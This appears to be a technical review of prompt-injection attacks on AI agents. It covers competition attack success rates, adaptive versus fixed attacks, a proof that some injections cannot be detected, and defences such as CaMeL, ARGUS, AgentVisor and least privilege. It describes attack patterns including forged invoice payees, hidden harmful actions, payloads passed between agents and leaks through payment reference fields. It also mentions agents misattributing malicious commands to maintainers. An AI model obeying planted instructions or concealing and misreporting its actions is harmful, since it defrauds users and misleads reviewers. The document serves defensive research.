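Competitions with cash prizes give a better idea of what skilled attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The security company Gray Swan then held a competition specifically on indirect injection in late 2025, with support from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

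Each of the 41 scenarios contained a conversation in progress and one place for the attacker's text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the rest, including SecAlign-70B. Because the rate counts only attacks that stayed concealed, it understates how often models followed injected instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its attack success rate.

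In other ways the conditions favoured the attacker, who could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most models ran with thinking turned off, and the attacker had only one turn to influence the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of rates in deployment.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a science exam correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on the exam. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's general ability.

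#### One model, several rates

At least four evaluations tested Claude Opus 4.5 against different attackers. The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from Anthropic's test of its own browser extension.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | People, with every attempt counted | 0.5% |
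| Replay of successful attacks from the competition | None; a fixed set of 2,679 attacks | 2.5% |
| Separate Gray Swan benchmark | Selected "very strong" attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Anthropic's browser test | A program combining known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |

The browser figures are percentages of individual attacks, even though the program could keep trying. The model looks much safer from the first row alone than from the 63% figure alone.

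If attempts on the benchmark were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would produce at least one success in 100 attempts about 99% of the time, rather than 63%. Some scenarios probably resist almost every attack while others fail within a few attempts, so a single average rate doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest scenarios are.

### Current models

Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results from July. The probability that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. The Space Lab mentions extra safeguards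 only for a separate browser test, so these figures are probably for the models without extra safeguards.

Anthropic also publishes results with and without its production safeguards. VentureBeat reported the figures below for the first two models, and The Space Lab reported those for Opus 5.

| Model and date | Task and attacker | Attempts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
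| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding, against Gray Swan's adaptive program Shade | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 3.70% | 0% |

The safeguards for Opus 5 are probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. Finding no vulnerable scenarios among 129 is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3%. The scenarios also can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

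Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, while the later Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time in a different one, so the newer model may not have been weaker.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than the larger Claude 5.5 models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating graphical interfaces. Most of the Haiku tests did not include the production safeguards.

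OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 produced lower attack success rates than Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The ranking of closely related models can depend on the test. Luna resisted indirect attacks best here, but Anthropic, as quoted by Schneier, calls the other GPT-5.6 variants less robust than Sol, and Luna was the only model to obey any of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed.

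GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came out after these tests, so none of the OpenAI figures apply to Astra, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro result doesn't show how Argon would perform.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Testing against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate protection, partly because developers can train on those attacks or similar ones. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its own models, to help the company improve those models. A later score on similar attacks may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the earlier ones.

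The way researchers collect attacks also favours strong models. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, then ran all 2,679 against every model. Most had succeeded against weaker models, and only 44 had broken Opus 4.5. Those 44 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark full of attacks that broke weak models will therefore give a strong model a low attack success rate, even if a skilled attacker could break it.

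An adaptive attacker studies the target's responses and revises the payload. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that such attacks could easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. The competition results support this finding, since successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

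Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, as well as a three-week public contest against complete production agents. Tests of complete agents should be more informative about deployment, since they include the harness and its safeguards.

### Whether injection is impossible to prevent

Better training and fresh tests can't help if the agent lacks the information to tell a legitimate request from an attack. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but the email is an attack if the sender made the approval up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from cases like this that the usual aim of separating instructions from data is misguided, because whether an action is appropriate depends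 on context, such as who sent the request, whose interests it affects and what the user has authorised.

Their proof compares two situations. In one the action is appropriate, in the other an attacker has arranged for the agent to see exactly the same thing. Let π be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, π is the same in both, so

P(act in the attack) + P(refuse the legitimate request) = π + (1 − π) = 1

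An agent that always helps with the legitimate request also always falls for the attack, and the only way to never fall for it is to always refuse the request. More training can't change this, because under every possible policy the agent either falls for the attack at least 50% of the time or refuses the legitimate request at least 50% of the time.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance system, it no longer sees the same thing in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and write that defences are not futile. They expect unresolvable cases to become more common as agents act more independently, though the theorem doesn't show this. The limit also applies to people, since a clerk with only the email couldn't tell whether the approval was real.

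Many attacks fall outside the proof. An agent summarising issues can refuse to send passwords to a stranger and still complete its task, so sending them is an avoidable mistake. Most failures in older benchmarks are probably of this kind.

#### What the experiments add

To see how often context can mislead an agent, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write deceptive emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, the assistant sent a reply that the user had not authorised, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

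The result is a strong reason to distrust tests that use fixed attacks, but it's weaker evidence that defense is impossible. The attacker had access to the assistant's system prompt. As in the SecAlign test, that prompt told the assistant not to ask the user before sending. Asking the user a single question would have exposed most of the false claims.

Other experiments in the same paper show that agents carry out fewer unauthorised requests when they have extra information. Agents first received authority for one type of action, then a request outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests with no earlier exchanges, but 7.0% after a history of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Stating the limits clearly had a larger effect. When one email thread combined an authorised task with an unauthorised message to an outsider, GPT-5.4 sent the message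 in 34% of scenarios, but in none once the user had said that outside messages needed approval.

Where ambiguity remains, the agent's operator still has a choice to make. If a share q of indistinguishable requests are attacks, each costing L_A when the agent acts, and refusing a legitimate request costs L_R, acting is worthwhile only when

q L_A < (1 − q) L_R

Suppose one refund request in 100 is false. If a wrongful payment is 20 times as harmful as a delay, the agent should pay. If it is 500 times as harmful, the agent should wait for confirmation. The proof shows that the agent can't avoid both errors, but an operator can still choose the policy that does less harm on average.

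### Attackers' costs

A defence that stops only some attacks can still be useful. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average to succeed once. At 0.5%, the average is 200. Each failure also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack, close the account behind it or patch the weakness. The lower rate could make the attack not worth trying for an attacker with one target and few opportunities.

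The argument is weaker for attacks that take almost no effort to send. Sending 200 emails is hardly more work than sending 12, and an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day. The attacker can also refine a payload against their own copy of the agent and send it only after it works. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A stronger model makes such an attack harder to find, but an attacker who finds one can use it on every customer of the same product until the developer finds out.

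## Limiting what a poisoned context can cause

Training and detection reduce the chance that an agent obeys a planted instruction, but some attempts will still succeed. The harm then depends on the software around the model. Suppose a company asks its agent to pay this month's invoice from a cleaning firm. An attacker has altered the invoice, adding a false claim that the firm has changed banks and an instruction to pay a new account that belongs to the attacker. Even if the agent believes the claim, the surrounding software may still be able to stop the payment.

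### A plan made before the agent reads the invoice

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text.

The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. If the user asked for payment to the account on file, a simplified program would be:

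```
invoice = read_file("march_invoice.pdf")
amount  = ask_reader(invoice, "What is the amount due?")
account = saved_account("Harper Cleaning")
send_money(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and stores the invoice in a variable whose contents never reach the planning model. On the next line, it passes the invoice to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools. The instruction to change the payee may well mislead this model, but the model can only return an amount, so the money goes to the saved account.

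The attacker could still change the amount. Many users would ask the agent to "pay the attached invoice", and the program would get the account number from the invoice too. The payment would then go to the attacker's account even though the plan hadn't changed.

CaMeL uses labels to deal with this problem. Each value has a label that records its sources and who may read it. If the program computes a value v from x₁ to xₙ, the label follows, in simplified form, from

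sources(v) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(v) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

So v keeps all the sources of its inputs, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. The company could require every payee's account number to come from the user or from its supplier records. The attacker's number came from the invoice, so the interpreter would refuse the payment. The rule would also block payments to a genuine supplier that had changed banks, until someone updated the records.

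### Security and lost utility

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's four environments, using both the benchmark's fixed payload and payloads that a program adapted to each defended agent. The five main models included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and kept the fixed payload's success rate below 10%. Rewording a payload should not help an attacker much against CaMeL, because its interpreter checks where a value came from, however persuasive the text is.

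CaMeL also lost more utility than any other defence on four of the five models. When there was no attack, two filters in the same test cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half, so CaMeL's loss on those four models was at least about a quarter. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompt-based defences on AgentDojo, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

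Some of the lost utility comes from poor tool documentation. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result before seeing it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add each tool's output format to its description before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. An operator only has to do this once for each set of tools.

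### Tasks that CaMeL can't serve

Better documentation doesn't help when the right action depends on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests specify the action and all its details. Others, such as "pay the attached invoice", specify the action but leave details to a document. The most open requests, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", leave even the action to the document.

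CaMeL can't properly handle requests of that last kind, because its planner can't see the list. The planner can write a program with branches for some possibilities, such as paying an invoice if it is due and scheduling it otherwise, and the invoice may then determine which branch runs. But the agent can't take an action that the program doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks failed for this reason. In other failed tasks, a tool couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued anyway. Similarly, CaMeL might pay last month's invoice if this month's were missing.

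The most open tasks, which CaMeL handles worst, are also the easiest to attack. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard payload succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of them, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the other two groups of tasks.

CaMeL also gives no protection if the attacker's text reaches the planner as trusted input. Trusted input includes the system prompt and tool descriptions, so a poisoned description of the payment tool could make the planner add a second transfer to the program. The interpreter would carry out that transfer as part of the legitimate plan. Signed system prompts and pinned tool descriptions are therefore still necessary.

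### When one agent instructs another

Many systems divide work among several agents, which gives untrusted text another way to reach a planner. One agent might read the invoice and another might make payments. If the first agent's findings become part of the second agent's instructions, the second agent's planner treats them as a request from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A payload in the applicant database passed through the first two agents without changing their plans, then reached the messaging agent as part of its instructions. That agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

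The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. The evaluation used MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that splits each environment's tools among several agents. The table shows the attack success rate over 949 cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
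|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every attack that got through had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. CaMeL clearly helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 already resisted every payload, so the test can't show whether CaMeL adds protection for that model against a stronger attacker.

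These experiments used no security policies, so they tested only whether planted text could change the plan, not how well labels would stop a substituted account number. The labels also have a known weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing Garby and colleagues, report that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a trusted label on a value even when untrusted data determined which value the program used.

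The utility loss seems to shrink as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' success rates by less than one further point.

### Auditing what a decision rests on

Another approach lets the agent read everything and choose its own actions, then checks each action before it runs. This suits open-ended tasks better. The check has to distinguish legitimate uses of outside text from malicious ones, and it usually relies on a model's judgement to do so.

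#### ARGUS

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records which texts and earlier actions influenced each new action. When the agent reads the invoice, a model splits it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous by looking for support in what the agent has already read. Nothing there supports the claim about a new bank, so the model labels that passage anomalous. The agent can still see the passage, but ARGUS will not accept it as the sole basis for an action that changes something.

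When the agent proposes the payment, ARGUS traces the amount and the account number to their source passages. Because the account number comes from an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support it. It also checks whether the payment stays within the user's original request. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the payment and returns a hint, such as to verify the payee, and the agent can try again.

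The ARGUS paper also introduces AgentLure, a benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. On this benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and auditor, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks, down from 92.5% without ARGUS. This is a difference of two tasks, since there were only 40. ARGUS used 1.24 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.1% to 5.0%.

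People who knew the whole design then rewrote the payloads, which raised the success rate on AgentLure to 5.9%. The rate rose most for attacks through messages between agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%. They produced only one final version of each payload, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

ARGUS can't verify whether a document is genuine. If the company has no other record of the cleaning firm's account, a forged invoice is the only evidence, so a payment to the attacker appears well supported. Weng and colleagues found such a case in their adaptive test and suggest using signed records and checking who issued a document.

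#### AgentVisor

AgentVisor, a design by Ying and colleagues, uses a second model to audit proposed tool calls. The auditor sees the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls. It doesn't see outside text such as the invoice, so it's harder for an attacker to address it directly.

The auditor checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If the user named the account, a payment to a different one should fail the last check, but if the user only said to pay the invoice, the auditor has little to compare the account number with. The record of earlier calls includes brief summaries of their results, so the attacker's number might appear there as an established fact.

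When a call fails a check, AgentVisor sends the agent an explanation of the problem and lets it revise the call once. In an experiment with indirect attacks, agents completed 66.7% of users' tasks with this correction step but only 13.3% when AgentVisor simply blocked the call. The standard design runs the revised call without auditing it again, so a second unsafe call could go through.

AgentVisor, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard payload against a GPT-4o agent from 45.14% to 0.69%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85% of tasks, the same as without AgentVisor. Tasks took 1.41 times as long without an attack and 1.71 times as long with one.

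The table compares the three designs. The results come from different models and attacks, so they don't provide a ranking.

| | CaMeL | ARGUS | AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the actions | A model that never reads outside text | The ordinary agent | The ordinary agent |
| What the check relies on | Labels and fixed policies | Models' judgement of the evidence | A model's judgement of the request and a short history |
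| Input it trusts | User's request, system prompt, tool descriptions | User's request, system prompt | User's request, system prompt |
| Main cost | Tasks it can't complete | Extra tokens | Extra time |
| How the altered invoice could succeed | No policy covers the payee | No other record of the account exists | The user never specified the account |

### Harm spread over several steps

An attack may succeed without any single step looking suspicious. Suppose the altered invoice leads the agent to update the cleaning firm's bank details in the supplier records, which looks routine. A week later, the agent pays the firm using those records. A policy that trusts the records would allow the payment unless the new account number still carried the label it had in the invoice.

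In October 2026, Liu, Han and colleagues (*Blocking at the Boundary*) studied attacks of this kind on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, using simulated office and programming tasks. They confirmed 479 attacks in which planted text influenced at least two connected steps, and most took three or more. In about four-fifths of the runs, the agent still delivered everything the user had asked for. The researchers kept only successful attacks, so these figures don't show how often such attacks work.

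In one case, an agent processing customer refunds read a planted false claim that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, found that they matched, and paid the refund again, although there was no valid reason to do so.

The researchers then gave several auditors the record up to each action with an outside effect, and asked whether to block that action. ARGUS did much worse than in its developers' tests. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model, it caught fewer than half of the harmful actions and blocked about a sixth to a third of the harmless ones. This was partly because ARGUS doesn't judge an agent's final messages, so harmful ones counted as misses. On tool calls alone, it caught about three-quarters of the harmful ones but still blocked many legitimate ones.

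Liu and colleagues' own auditor checks separately whether a text supplied a value and whether it supplied the reason for acting. For example, a payment processor's reply may supply the amount of a refund, but it shouldn't be the reason for issuing another one. With Claude Sonnet 5, this auditor caught about 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. Its results varied more with GPT-5.5. The auditors worked from recordings, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done after a block. The researchers also didn't test attacks on the auditor itself.

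### Least privilege

A simpler way to limit harm is to give the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that pays invoices could have permission to pay existing suppliers up to a monthly limit, but not to add a supplier or change bank details. If the payment system enforces those limits, they hold even if the model follows planted instructions.

The permissions must cover the details of an action as well as the choice of tool. ToolFilter, one of the defences that Weng and colleagues compared with ARGUS, uses the request to decide which tools the agent may call. It reduced attack success on AgentLure to 8.8%, but the agent completed only 65.0% of its ordinary tasks. It would also fail in the invoice example, because the legitimate payment and the attacker's payment use the same tool.

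Narrower permissions can work better. Progent applies a privilege policy to individual tool calls and can update the policy during a task. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. Progent reduced utility by at most seven percentage points across the models. But for many of the most open-ended requests, its policy allowed only tools that read data, which protects the user but also prevents the agent from doing the job.

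#### Private data and outbound channels

An attacker can use an agent to steal data only if the agent can both read the data and send it out. An operator can split these abilities between agents. For example, one agent might read customer records without access to the internet or outside email, while another sends messages but sees only the text it needs. EchoLeak would have been much less serious if Copilot had been unable to make outside web requests after reading private files.

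Complete separation is often impractical. For example, an accounting agent may have to read private invoices and email a summary to an outside accountant. CaMeL's labels allow a narrower rule, under which the interpreter permits an email containing private data only if the recipient is allowed to read that data.

The operator also has to consider channels that don't look like messages. An agent without email access could still leak a customer's details through the reference field of a payment. Limiting payments to known suppliers would stop an attacker from receiving those details directly, and a fixed format for the reference would leave little room for stolen text.

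### What current products do

OpenAI's, Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation for their agents mainly describes permissions, restricted environments and approval requests. Typical examples are Codex's shell sandbox, Claude Code's permission settings, the author filter on Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's classifier for risky actions.

Unlike CaMeL, these measures don't track the origin of each value through a task. They also wouldn't reliably protect against the altered invoice. A sandbox around the shell doesn't restrict a payment tool on an outside server, and a permission to make payments allows payment to either the old account or the new one unless it also restricts the payee.

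### What a person can approve

If the rules allow an action, a person may still have to approve it. This works well for obviously wrong actions, such as a payment to a stranger for ten times the expected sum, but badly when the action looks normal and only the reason for it is false. Someone reviewing the repeated refund would have seen a real order, the right customer and the right amount. The agent's explanation would probably have repeated the false claim that the first refund had failed. In tests by Choi and colleagues, coding agents similarly attributed a malicious command to the project's maintainer.

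The altered invoice creates the same problem. The approval request might show the cleaning firm's name, the usual amount and an account number that nobody at the company remembers. To make the review useful, the harness should highlight that the account number came from today's invoice and differs from the one used for earlier payments. Origin labels can supply this information without relying on the agent. The reviewer needs to see the exact value and its source, as when confirming a memory write.

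The agent also needs approval before it changes the supplier record, because a later payment will match the changed record. To avoid approval fatigue, people should review only unusual payments, and limits on what the agent can do should cover routine ones.

Even a careful reviewer can't verify the new account from the invoice alone. They need a source the attacker couldn't have altered, such as the cleaning firm's phone number in the company's older records. A call takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for a new payee or a large payment but not for every invoice.
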